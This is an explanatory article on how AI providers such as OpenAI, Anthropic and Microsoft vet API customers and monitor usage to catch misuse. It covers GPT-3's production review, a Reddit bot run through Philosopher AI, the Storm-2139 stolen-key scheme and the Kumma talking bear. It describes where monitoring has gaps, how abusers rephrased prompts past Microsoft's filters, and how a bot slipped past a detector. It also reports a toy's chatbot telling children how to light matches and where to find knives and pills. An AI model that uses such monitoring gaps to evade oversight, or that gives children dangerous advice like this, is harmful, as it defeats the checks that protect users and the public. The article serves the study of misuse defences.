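# What API use-case review and usage monitoring have revealed about catching AI misuse

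## How providers can control a model they host

A company that has trained a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can let other people use it in two ways. It can make the model open-weight by publishing its parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Or it can keep the model on its own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests over the internet and receive the model's text. OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared misuse, and Anthropic sells access to Claude through one today.

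The provider is the company that hosts the model. A developer is a customer who builds an application on the provider's API, and an end user is a person who uses that application. If a tutoring firm builds a mathematics chatbot on GPT-3, for example, the firm is the developer and its pupils are the end users. The provider sees requests from the firm's account but may not know who the pupils are. When people use ChatGPT or Claude directly, the provider can at least look at their accounts.

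### Hosted and downloaded models

Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that a trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing the model file gives people both, while hosting the model lets them use it without getting the file. His example of a compromise is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published it without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model didn't work without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. No amount of published information limits people to good uses of a model. A company also can't take back a published file or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

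A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, limit how many it accepts, monitor what people ask for, and later withdraw access from one customer or all of them. It loses most of these controls when people can download the model. The developer can still train the model to refuse certain requests, but users can retrain it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that people who download a model can also disable its content filters, and that misuse is then hard to track.

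A provider can still lose control of a model it hosts. Customers can share their passwords, and somebody can leak the model's weights. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI began hosting it. A customer can also copy a hosted model by training another model on its answers (distillation).

### One request, from sign-up to answer

A provider can check who its customers are. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask a person for a government-issued ID and a selfie, or a business for its registration documents, before giving them access to certain models and features. One person can verify only one account or organisation, which should make it harder for a customer to return under a new name. A customer who fails the check keeps the access it already had, so the check limits access to particular models and features, not to the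 whole API.

If the provider reviews use cases, it next checks the proposed application before it may go live. The firm would describe its chatbot and explain how it will keep pupils to mathematics. One method, described by Shevlane, is to put each pupil's question at the end of a template of sample answers, including a polite refusal to discuss a presidential election. In theory, the provider could later notice from the prompts that the firm had widened the chatbot's scope without saying so. OpenAI relied heavily on such reviews at first. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), it let developers launch without waiting for approval in October 2022, and in November it stopped asking them to register applications and relied on monitoring. The version in force since 20 November 2026 requires prior approval only in narrower cases, such as services that give third parties direct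 access to OpenAI's models.

Once the chatbot is live, a rate limit caps how much it may request in a given time, while a quota caps the total. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists protection against abuse as one purpose, along with fair access and managing server load. The limits apply to an organisation or a project, not to a single end user, and they rise automatically with spending. The monthly usage cap is $500 for an organisation that has bought $5 of credit and $200,000 for one that has bought $500 in total. A new customer with bad intentions therefore starts with low limits but can raise them for a fairly small sum.

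A request within the limits reaches the model, which may decline it because of its training. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. A refusal alone doesn't close the account or stop the user from rephrasing the request.

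Classifiers, programs that score a text or an account's activity for signs of forbidden use, run alongside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each a version of Claude prompted or trained to detect one type of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt to steer the answer, or stop the answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes holding back a reply until further checks have passed. Classifiers miss some misuse and flag some harmless use, and since most use is harmless, false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a block is not in itself evidence of a violation.

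OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The organisation faces these penalties even if the requests come from a single user, such as a pupil who keeps asking a firm's mathematics chatbot about nerve agents.

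Human reviewers examine conversations flagged by an automated system or, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), reported by a user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user, which can mean disabling the account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Occasionally OpenAI also makes a referral, a report to the police on its own initiative, when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

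| Control | When it acts | What the provider has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Before use | Identity or business documents |
| Use-case review | Before use | The developer's description of the application |
| Rate limit | During use | The volume of requests from an organisation or project |
| Model's own refusal | During use | The message and the conversation around it |
| Classifier | During use, or afterwards on stored traffic | A single message, or an account's activity |
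| Human review | After a flag or a report | The flagged exchange and the account's history |
| Ban | After review, or automatically past a threshold | The account's history and its links to other accounts |
| Referral | After a deeper investigation | All of the above |

An application form can mislead, and even an honest one from the tutoring firm wouldn't show what its pupils will type. Messages show actual use, but OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may look harmless when the pattern across several conversations does not. Anthropic addresses this with hierarchical summarisation, which condenses each interaction into a summary and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an automated influence operation (a deceptive attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it) even if every post looks ordinary. Anthropic also looks for unusual spikes in account activity and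 compares its records with outside reports of attacks to find abuse its detectors missed.

These controls work less well when people use the model through a developer's application. OpenAI invites developers to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user to every request, as does Anthropic in its *API safeguards tools*, but neither requires it. The identifier lets the provider block a single user. Without it, suspicious activity can lead OpenAI to suspend the entire organisation's access for a time, according to its *Cybersecurity checks*. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties API warnings to violations across the customer's whole account. When OpenAI has agreed to retain none of an organisation's data, it adds checks on each request, presumably because reviewers would have little stored history to consult.

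### What counts as misuse

Misuse means a breach of the provider's usage policy, its published rules on what people may use its models for. Misuse in this sense only partly overlaps with harmful use. OpenAI's current list forbids weapons development, but it also forbids academic dishonesty and unsolicited safety testing. A harmful use that no rule covers is awkward for a provider to act on. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it took longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

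Providers also change their rules. In February 2021 OpenAI made explicit that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts on GPT-3. The 2026 policy has no such category, though it does forbid spam and political campaigning. It also has a long passage on distillation, which covers training data as well as labels, scores and rankings that feed into a rival model. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents this as a clarification of existing restrictions. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* applied its extra requirements for legal, financial and similar uses only to consumer-facing products, whereas the current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about an individual. Violation counts from different years may therefore measure different things, even at the same company.

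### Where the evidence comes from

In 2022, OpenAI and its competitors Cohere and AI21 Labs published a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models*, that called on providers to disclose lessons about safety and misuse. But *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found little public information on how companies enforce their policies. Of 14 developers, 10 had disclosed some high-level details of enforcement and only 8 had disclosed whether users could appeal. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. The paper contrasts this with social media companies, which regularly publish enforcement reports, and raises the possibility that some AI companies' policies are mostly public relations.

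Providers now publish more about misuse. Retrospectives such as *Lessons learned* look back over a period and can be candid about mistakes, but they contain few numbers. In that one, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" but did not break the figure down. Threat reports, in which a provider describes misuse it found and stopped, give much more detail about single cases. OpenAI had been issuing them for two years by the time of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), an overview by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, lists similar reports from Anthropic. It also mentions an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about threats with one another, though that information need not become public.

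Transparency figures have the widest coverage and are the hardest to interpret. In January, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported that the company had banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. The July update gave 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. Abuse may have grown that fast, detection may have improved, or Anthropic may have started banning for more reasons. The total also includes people who broke the terms of service or signed up from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so it is a poor measure of harm. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about a tenth of the number of appeals. These figures don't count people who were wrongly banned and never appealed.

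The figures on child sexual abuse material are easier to interpret because they separate the methods of detection. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploads against databases of known material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier for material not yet in any database. Few other kinds of misuse have a comparable database of known examples.

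Other evidence comes from outside the companies. Journalists sometimes find misuse that a provider missed, although a lot of press coverage, including the Bloomberg Government article on ChatGPT's refusal, only repeats a provider's own report. Lawsuits can force companies to release internal records. Researchers can test the models and any monitoring products on sale, but they can't access the most important monitors. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared such products without access to the main AI companies' in-house systems, and described those systems as having no known public evaluation.

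The main problem with this record is that it includes only cases that a provider detected and then decided to publish. Anthropic shares its findings "when relevant", according to its *Threat Intelligence*. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity, which are a subset of its bans. Cases that a provider missed come to light only if an outsider finds them or harm follows, and quiet misses probably never do. Because known successes and known failures come to light in different ways, nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Even a provider that published everything would describe only part of the activity, since OpenAI observes that the people behind threats seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several companies' models.

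Single cases can still teach something, provided that one asks the same four questions of each:

- Who noticed? It might have been the provider's own systems, a developer, a reporter or a victim.
- After how long? The clock should start at the first forbidden use, since a fast response to an alarm is little comfort if the alarm came months late.
- What harm had the user done by then? Sometimes the answer is none, and sometimes the harm is how anyone found out.
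- Could the user return? A banned person may open a new account, go through another developer's application, switch to another provider or download an open-weight model. OpenAI can block the identifier of one end user permanently, but it warns developers that the block works only if they keep that person from signing up again.

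## OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 as a private beta, so developers had to apply for access and wait. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing GPT-3: it wanted to make money, it feared misuse, and few smaller companies could afford to run such a large model themselves. OpenAI had already worried that people would use GPT-2, the previous model, for disinformation, and that worry influenced much of what it did next.

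A developer who got off the waiting list could experiment with GPT-3 but couldn't yet launch a product. That took a second approval, which OpenAI called production review. By September 2020 the announcement included five questions that reviewers asked about each application:

- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
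- Who are the end users?

By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and OpenAI reviewed all of them, according to its *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). A small team could review that many products but couldn't have read all their output. GPT-3 was generating 4.5 billion words a day, which would take one person 300,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

### What developers had to submit

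OpenAI's *Pre-Launch Review Request* form, which the company later withdrew, gives a good idea of the information reviewers had. Developers gave their name, company, website and LinkedIn profile, confirmed that they had read the guidelines, and described the product in no more than five lines. They stated how much text an end user could enter and how much the model could return. They also described their customers, any free trial and their safeguards, and asked for a quota. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, says the form also asked about developers' plans for growth.

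OpenAI also asked developers for a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate, so that reviewers could see how the product handled it. But developers chose that input themselves and could pick an easy one. OpenAI wrote in 2021 that it also "red teamed" applications, meaning it deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses, but it didn't say how many.

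A reply typically came within two business days and contained an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a forum thread begun by jkane, an OpenAI employee explained that the review was mainly about safety and that a high-level summary of the system was enough. A refusal wasn't always final. The employee said OpenAI wanted to help people get approved, so it tried to give feedback that would let them amend a rejected product.

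Developers could partly predict the outcome of a review from OpenAI's use-case guidelines. Shevlane describes three groups of uses: those OpenAI considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage; those it disallowed, such as spam; and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. The example project in Packt's handbook, described there as "almost-always approvable", answers questions only from a file the developer has prepared. Some rules applied across these groups. In the forum thread *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, a member replying to Harish quoted a ban on applications that mislead end users into thinking a human is writing.

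### Why open-ended applications worried OpenAI most

OpenAI called an application open-ended if it let end users easily generate large amounts of text from their own prompts. It considered such applications "especially susceptible to misuse". They are susceptible because the user gets much the same general use of GPT-3 as the developer, without having applied to OpenAI for it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a report on how propagandists might use such models, raises the same problem and suggests that providers could forbid developers to build anything that passes arbitrary text from other people to the model.

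Two invented products show how the questions worked. One summarises customer complaints for the staff of online shops. The other is a website where anyone can type a prompt and get an article.

| Reviewer's question | Complaint summariser | Free-form text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Supported use? | Probably, since it does one routine business task | Hard to say, since users decide what to write |
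| How open-ended? | Barely: complaints go in and 60 words come out | Almost completely: any prompt, long answers |
| How risky? | Staff may read a wrong or offensive summary | Users may publish spam, fake reviews or propaganda |
| Plan for misuse? | Length caps, staff logins | Filters, user checks and monitoring, all of which have to work |
| End users? | Employees of known shops | Anyone with an email address |

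An employee could misuse the summariser by pasting in an instruction instead of a complaint, but a limit of 60 words and a login that identifies the employee would leave little reason to try. The generator would need a redesign. Its developer might restrict it to product descriptions, check who the customers are and have an editor approve each text before publication. These changes would make it a different product, which was largely what the review was meant to achieve.

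OpenAI's list of possible constraints included a human in the loop, restrictions on who could use the application, filtering of outputs, limits on length and topic, and active monitoring. By March 2021 it required developers to add measures such as rate limits, user verification and testing, or human review before launch. A human editor can stop offensive text from reaching the public, but this doesn't help if the editor is using the application to produce spam. User verification does little to prevent a first offence, though it makes a ban harder to evade.

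OpenAI also supplied a free content filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. It set this filter to err on the side of caution, accepting that the filter would flag more harmless text.

A quota small enough to stop a spam campaign would also have stopped many honest businesses, because even a small budget bought a lot of text. On the form, OpenAI told developers that $100 would buy just under 1.7 million tokens (the word fragments in which it measures text) from davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. At roughly 750 words per 1,000 tokens, that is about 1.3 million words, or some 25,000 posts of 50 words each, minus whatever the prompts use up.

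The boundaries were also less clear than they appeared in the guidelines. In jkane's thread, another developer described a possible way around the limits on summarising, which was to upload the text as a document and ask OpenAI's question-answering tool to summarise it. The developer asked whether this counted as user input and, more generally, whether a product in a grey area was likely to pass review.

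### What OpenAI learned about misuse

In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list. Developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, but they still needed approval before going live. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to its progress with safeguards. It also published new content guidelines with nine prohibited categories, including hate, political campaigning, spam and malware. It banned adult content, including some harmless text, because its system couldn't yet reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses.

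Peter Welinder, then OpenAI's vice president of products and partnerships, discussed the change in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). He said that the rate of misuse OpenAI had identified so far had "been really, really low". This may well have been true, but it covers only the misuse that OpenAI identified, so a company with poor detection could honestly say the same. Welinder gave no figure that an outsider could check.

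Less than four months later, in its March 2022 retrospective, OpenAI reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" who were trying to misuse GPT-3. The two statements can both be true, since tens of thousands of developers were using the API and a few hundred offenders would be a small share of them. But this may not be the right comparison, because OpenAI didn't say whether an "actor" was a developer, an end user or could be either.

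According to the retrospective, OpenAI had built its guidelines and detection around dangers that it and outside researchers had predicted, mainly misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its model for writing code. The misuse OpenAI encountered was much more varied, and included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some kinds of misuse at all, and others were more common than it had expected.

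Influence operations were not necessarily rare. People who run them have good reason to hide, while someone acting out a racist fantasy may not bother to, so the mix of cases OpenAI caught depended partly on how easy each kind was to spot. But OpenAI had prepared for propaganda and still found a lot of other misuse, which is decent evidence that its predictions were too narrow.

OpenAI had capped the length of GPT-3's output because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It then ran a pilot that let a small number of customers generate longer texts, and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. It came to think the greater danger might be short posts, which make misleading material look popular and which a length cap does not prevent.

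The pilot is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI published neither the number of customers nor their rates of violation, and the customers it picked were presumably more trustworthy than average, so length limits might matter more for the general public. Still, OpenAI had imposed a restriction on every developer based on a plausible theory, then tested it and found little benefit. Few of its other early restrictions have this much published evidence for or against them.

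The dates also fit OpenAI's admission that it acted slowly where it had no clear policy. According to OpenAI's changelog, the guidelines had no section on content until November 2021, 17 months after launch. Before that, they dealt mostly with types of application. OpenAI maintained that it had always prohibited hate speech, but reviewers sorting products into approvable and disallowed uses had less guidance when a product was acceptable but the text it produced was not.

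In the retrospective, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. It gave none when it explained the end of application review in November 2022 and March 2023, and the monitoring passage in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains none either. Even a rough breakdown would have helped, because OpenAI did not say in the retrospective how many of the hundreds had passed a review, how many were using an approved developer's product, and how many had never applied to launch anything.

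### Project December and the cost of saying no

Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, built a chatbot on GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 using a login borrowed from a beta tester, and opened it to the public as Project December. Visitors could talk to ready-made characters, such as a friendly companion called Samantha after the AI in the film *Her*, or create their own. One man created an imitation of his dead fiancée.

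When OpenAI learned of Project December, it told Rohrer to dilute the project to prevent possible misuse or shut it down, according to the technology site Futurism. NDTV reported that on 1 September 2021 he posted OpenAI's email, called it Samantha's death sentence, and complained that he had never dealt with "such a group of unimaginative, uncurious people". The project had been public for about a year by then.

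The site was easy to refuse under OpenAI's criteria because anyone could use it, and users decided who the chatbot was and what it talked about. OpenAI wanted chatbots to have a clear purpose for a business or its users. A reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* quotes the explanation in OpenAI's documentation, which lists false medical information, discriminatory views, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence as risks. Several of these can happen without a malicious user. A bad reply from a chatbot for people in mourning could plausibly do more damage than one from a chatbot that teaches mathematics.

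OpenAI objected that the project could be misused, but the reports describe no actual harm. They do describe a use that nobody had planned for and that mattered to at least one person. An opinion piece in The Next Web (2021) defended OpenAI by dismissing the project as silly snake oil. That is a poor defence of a safety review, because whether a chatbot is silly has little to do with whether it is dangerous. An OpenAI employee had also agreed in jkane's thread that the review wasn't meant to judge how compelling an idea was.

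One developer wrote in the chatbot thread that the rules had changed halfway through development and no longer allowed their application. Another argued that a character in a game can't mislead anyone about a medical emergency, and suspected that OpenAI had banned romantic or sexual replies to protect its image. A third gave the guidelines some support, reporting that a general-knowledge chatbot their team had built without content filters replied that using certain racist words was not racist.

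The review had blocked a kind of product that OpenAI soon wanted to advertise. In March 2023, 18 months after Rohrer's post, OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* showcased Snapchat's My AI, which it described as "a friendly, customizable chatbot". The refusal in 2021 may still have been reasonable when OpenAI made it, because by 2023 OpenAI had better models and better monitoring, and Snap is a large company with a reputation to lose.

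### What reviewers could know from a form

Reviewers could learn from a form who was responsible for a product, what it was for and whether its developer had thought about misuse at all. OpenAI could then reject applications that openly described a prohibited use, ask for safeguards before launch, and compare later traffic with the developer's description. The review probably also deterred some people from applying, though there is no way to count them.

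Reviewers had to trust developers a good deal, since a developer could change the product the day after approval. They also could not foresee what end users would type. This became a problem for the text game AI Dungeon in 2021, when monitoring revealed what some players were writing.

Many abusers also did not need to launch an application. A person who wants advertisements for a fake cure needs only the text, which they can generate from an experimental account and paste elsewhere. After OpenAI removed the waiting list, such a person could sign up without a reviewer considering their plans. Others used somebody else's access, as Rohrer did at first and the operator of a Reddit bot did in 2020. Production review was therefore best suited to developers who intended to build a public product and were willing to describe it, and most of them were probably not the people OpenAI was worried about.

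### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI loosened its review procedure in steps. During the first half of 2022 it simplified the guidelines for copywriting and articles, then reorganised the rules around categories of application. Its joint statement with Cohere and AI21 Labs that June still listed approving applications before production as a way to enforce usage rules, alongside rate limits, filtering and monitoring.

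On 25 October 2022, OpenAI began letting developers launch as soon as they submitted its *App Registration* form, provided they followed the policies and sent an identifier for each end user. The new form asked for much less than the old one. Developers gave a description of about two sentences, a single recording of under two minutes and their own confirmation that the product complied. OpenAI no longer told them to demonstrate an inappropriate input.

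Developers in *New Open AI App Review Process*, another forum thread, had mixed feelings. One welcomed the speed, recalling long delays under the old system despite its two-day target. Another worried about spending months on a product only to learn after launch that they had misread the rules. Under the old procedure, that developer would have had an answer, though perhaps a slow one, before customers depended on the product.

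Self-certification lasted 15 days. On 9 November OpenAI ended registration and said that it would look for violations using both automated and manual methods. The forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* contains a fuller version of the notice, in which OpenAI predicted that the change would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". OpenAI had probably already decided to end registration, since two weeks is too short to learn much from a trial of self-certification.

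OpenAI gave two further reasons for removing the review in March 2023. Its launch post for the new API said that better automated monitoring had made this possible. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps*, OpenAI also argued that reviewers had approved the overwhelming majority of applications anyway.

The approval rate is weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. Developers had to confirm that they had read the guidelines, so those with ideas that had no chance of approval may never have applied. OpenAI's staff tried to help others fix their products until they could pass. If a developer added user verification to get approved, the application counts as an approval even though the review made the product safer. Measuring the review's effect would require comparing misuse in reviewed and unreviewed applications, and OpenAI has published no such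 comparison.

The case for monitoring is better. Monitoring can cover every account, including those of people who never launch anything, and it examines what they actually write. If the misuse in OpenAI's retrospective was typical, much misuse would not have shown up on an application form. This supports adding monitoring more clearly than dropping review, since a provider can do both. But reviewers cost money and delay customers, and the number of developers was growing.

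Commercial pressure surely played a part. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* notes that companies selling access to models have strong incentives to forgo burdensome reviews. It also describes a collective action problem in which one strict provider achieves little if propagandists can go to a laxer one, so each provider has a reason to be less strict. In March 2023, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that one of the company's biggest focuses was how to become "super friendly to developers". OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks after it ended registration. ChatGPT lets people type whatever they like, which made it about as open-ended as an application can be by the standards of 2020.

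In February 2023 OpenAI merged its rules on applications and content into one usage policy. The policy described enforcement after the fact. If OpenAI discovered that a product broke the rules, it might ask the developer for changes, and it could suspend or close the account after repeated or serious violations. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from the following month, describes a system of classifiers, warnings, suspensions and bans. Reviewers check that the classifiers are blocking the right content, and staff investigate anomalies in API traffic to find new types of abuse.

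Developers now had no obvious place to ask some questions that a reviewer might have settled. In the thread about the end of registration, a developer asked whether OpenAI allowed products in which each customer supplies their own API key, the secret code that links requests to an account. Other members guessed at the answer and at how OpenAI might detect the practice, but nobody was sure. In October 2022 a developer also had to send end-user identifiers in order to launch, but today they are optional.

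## Misuse through someone else's access

An API key identifies a customer, not the person typing, so anyone who uses the customer's application or steals the key sends requests under the customer's name. Within four months of GPT-3's release, somebody was using another person's application to pass off generated posts as a human's on one of the largest online forums.

### The bot on Reddit

In autumn 2020 an account named thegentlemetre began answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users on the discussion site Reddit. It posted about once a minute and stayed active for more than a week, according to The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020). It probably worked in bursts, because posting once a minute nonstop would total 10,000 posts in a week, and The Next Web found only hundreds still on the site.

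Most of the posts were harmless. The most popular was a story about a colony of humans living in elevator shafts. Others promoted conspiracy theories, and one replied to someone who had asked formerly suicidal people for advice. The bot's reply credited parents, teachers and friends with keeping its author alive. It received 157 upvotes and some heartfelt replies, presumably from people who thought its author had really been suicidal.

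The speed of its posts exposed the bot. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (The Independent, 2020) recounts that one Reddit user asked how anybody could write such long, deep posts so rapidly. Philip Winston, a software engineer, saw the question and looked into the account. Gizmodo Australia reported that some of its long replies had appeared within a minute of the questions they answered. Winston thought the writing was "incredibly good", so a reader who saw only one or two posts would have had little reason to suspect a bot.

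The text reminded Winston of GPT-3, and he posted his suspicion on a Reddit forum about the model. Another member, Wiskkey, noticed that the posts were structured like the output of Philosopher AI, a GPT-3 application by the developer Murat Ayfer that answered philosophical questions. One comment, about the fictional monster Cthulhu, still contained the label "Phil. AI:" in two places. Wiskkey told Ayfer, who confirmed that the text came from his application and wrote that its bot detection "seems to be broken". He promised to fix it immediately, and the account stopped posting.

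Ayfer had taken reasonable precautions. He didn't allow automated use of Philosopher AI, according to the 311 Institute, and he had a detector to enforce the rule. An OpenAI reviewer who asked how he planned to deal with misuse would have liked these precautions. But the detector failed, and Ayfer seems to have learned this from a stranger on Reddit.

Neither The Next Web nor The Independent reports that OpenAI played any part in the discovery. The bot's requests would have reached OpenAI through Ayfer's account, mixed with those of his other visitors, and a request for thoughts on Cthulhu would have looked normal coming from Philosopher AI. The deception took place on Reddit, which OpenAI wasn't monitoring. Neither outlet identified the operator, who could have moved to another GPT-3 application and posted more slowly.

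### Stolen keys at Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its customers through the Azure OpenAI Service, so Microsoft is the provider in this case. It restricts the service to customers who meet its eligibility criteria. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), customers must also supply accurate contact details and take responsibility for what their end users do. These checks are of little use once someone else has the customer's API key.

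In late July 2024, Phillip Misner, the head of Microsoft's AI incident detection and response team, learned that somebody was using a customer's stolen key to make sexualised images of celebrities. His team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, and Microsoft began a company-wide security response. In its account, Microsoft doesn't say whether a classifier, a customer or something else first alerted the team. It also doesn't say when the misuse began, so readers can't tell how quickly the company noticed.

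Microsoft calls the group behind the scheme Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), some members built the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the rest used them to make images. Microsoft says customers had left their keys exposed on a public platform, though its lawyers concede they don't know how the group obtained every key. The victims included companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

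The group made thousands of abusive images of celebrities, women and people of colour. Many of the images were sexually explicit, and others were violent or hateful. Microsoft's filters blocked some requests, but users kept rephrasing them until some got through. The company strengthened the filters afterwards.

Besides filtering, Microsoft looks for patterns of abuse across each customer's traffic. It normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorised employees can read what the system flags. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem. This is a sensible way to treat a firm with one badly behaved user. If a thief is using the customer's key, the customer at least learns from the email that something is wrong.

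Customers who handle confidential data can apply to have this monitoring switched off. If Microsoft approves, it stores none of their prompts. Microsoft limits the option to customers who meet extra criteria and whose uses carry a low risk of harm. But someone who stole such a customer's key would get the same exemption without being vetted.

Monitoring content alone would also have missed some of the people involved. The amended complaint covers seven unnamed users, and Microsoft found no sign that three of them had made anything that broke its content rules. Their offence was using someone else's access, so Microsoft had to know that the keys were stolen to catch them.

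Microsoft sued ten unidentified people on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It accused them of computer fraud and racketeering, among other things. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the scheme. In *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Steven Masada, a lawyer in the company's Digital Crimes Unit, said he expected the seizure to help investigators find out who ran the scheme and how they made money from it.

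After the case became public in January 2025, some members of the group posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members, and one email pointed to a chat server that allegedly sold access for more than $100, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme*. The tips helped Microsoft name four defendants in February, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

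Microsoft described the lawsuit as a powerful deterrent. The panic among members gives this some support, but the company published no figures on how much abuse continued afterwards. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's cases that runs to June 2026, credits the action with cutting off the group's revenue. It includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from other cases, but no arrest or judgment for Storm-2139. The lawsuit exposed several people and took away a website they depended on, which is more than an account ban could have done, but it is much less clear whether it stopped them for good.

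### Kumma, the talking bear

Kumma is a plush bear with a microphone and a speaker. Its maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, sold it for $99 and used an OpenAI model to generate the bear's replies. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published a report on AI toys that included tests of Kumma and three competitors.

The bear had very few safeguards. Combs (2025) reported that it gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in depth in conversations of more than ten minutes. Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a law firm's summary of the tests, adds that the bear advised on where to find knives, pills and plastic bags. PIRG's testers had to bring up a sexual topic first, but the bear then became more graphic and introduced new sexual ideas, according to the passage of their report that AFP quoted. A young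 child may be unlikely to start such a conversation but seems much more likely to ask a toy where the matches are.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy soon after the report came out. On 14 November PIRG announced that OpenAI had told it of the suspension, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. In a statement that appeared in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, it said the ban covered every developer on its API and that "we monitor and enforce" the rules.

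Nothing in that statement indicates that OpenAI's monitoring had already flagged the bear. Perhaps few children had had such a conversation with it, so there was little to flag. But OpenAI could have found the problem the way PIRG did, by getting a bear and talking to it for a while.

Unlike in the other two cases, no end user had to do anything wrong with Kumma. The developer had built a product for children that couldn't reliably behave appropriately for them. A review before launch might have caught this, though a short demonstration probably wouldn't have. In its old production review, OpenAI asked for videos of up to two minutes, while PIRG's worst conversations lasted ten.

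FoloToy suspended sales of all its toys and announced a safety audit. About a week later, the Kumma bear was back on sale at the same price. It isn't clear which company's model it then used. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now ran on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* cited one saying that the toys were "powered by GPT-4o", an OpenAI model, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently lifted the suspension. Neither company had confirmed this, according to *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

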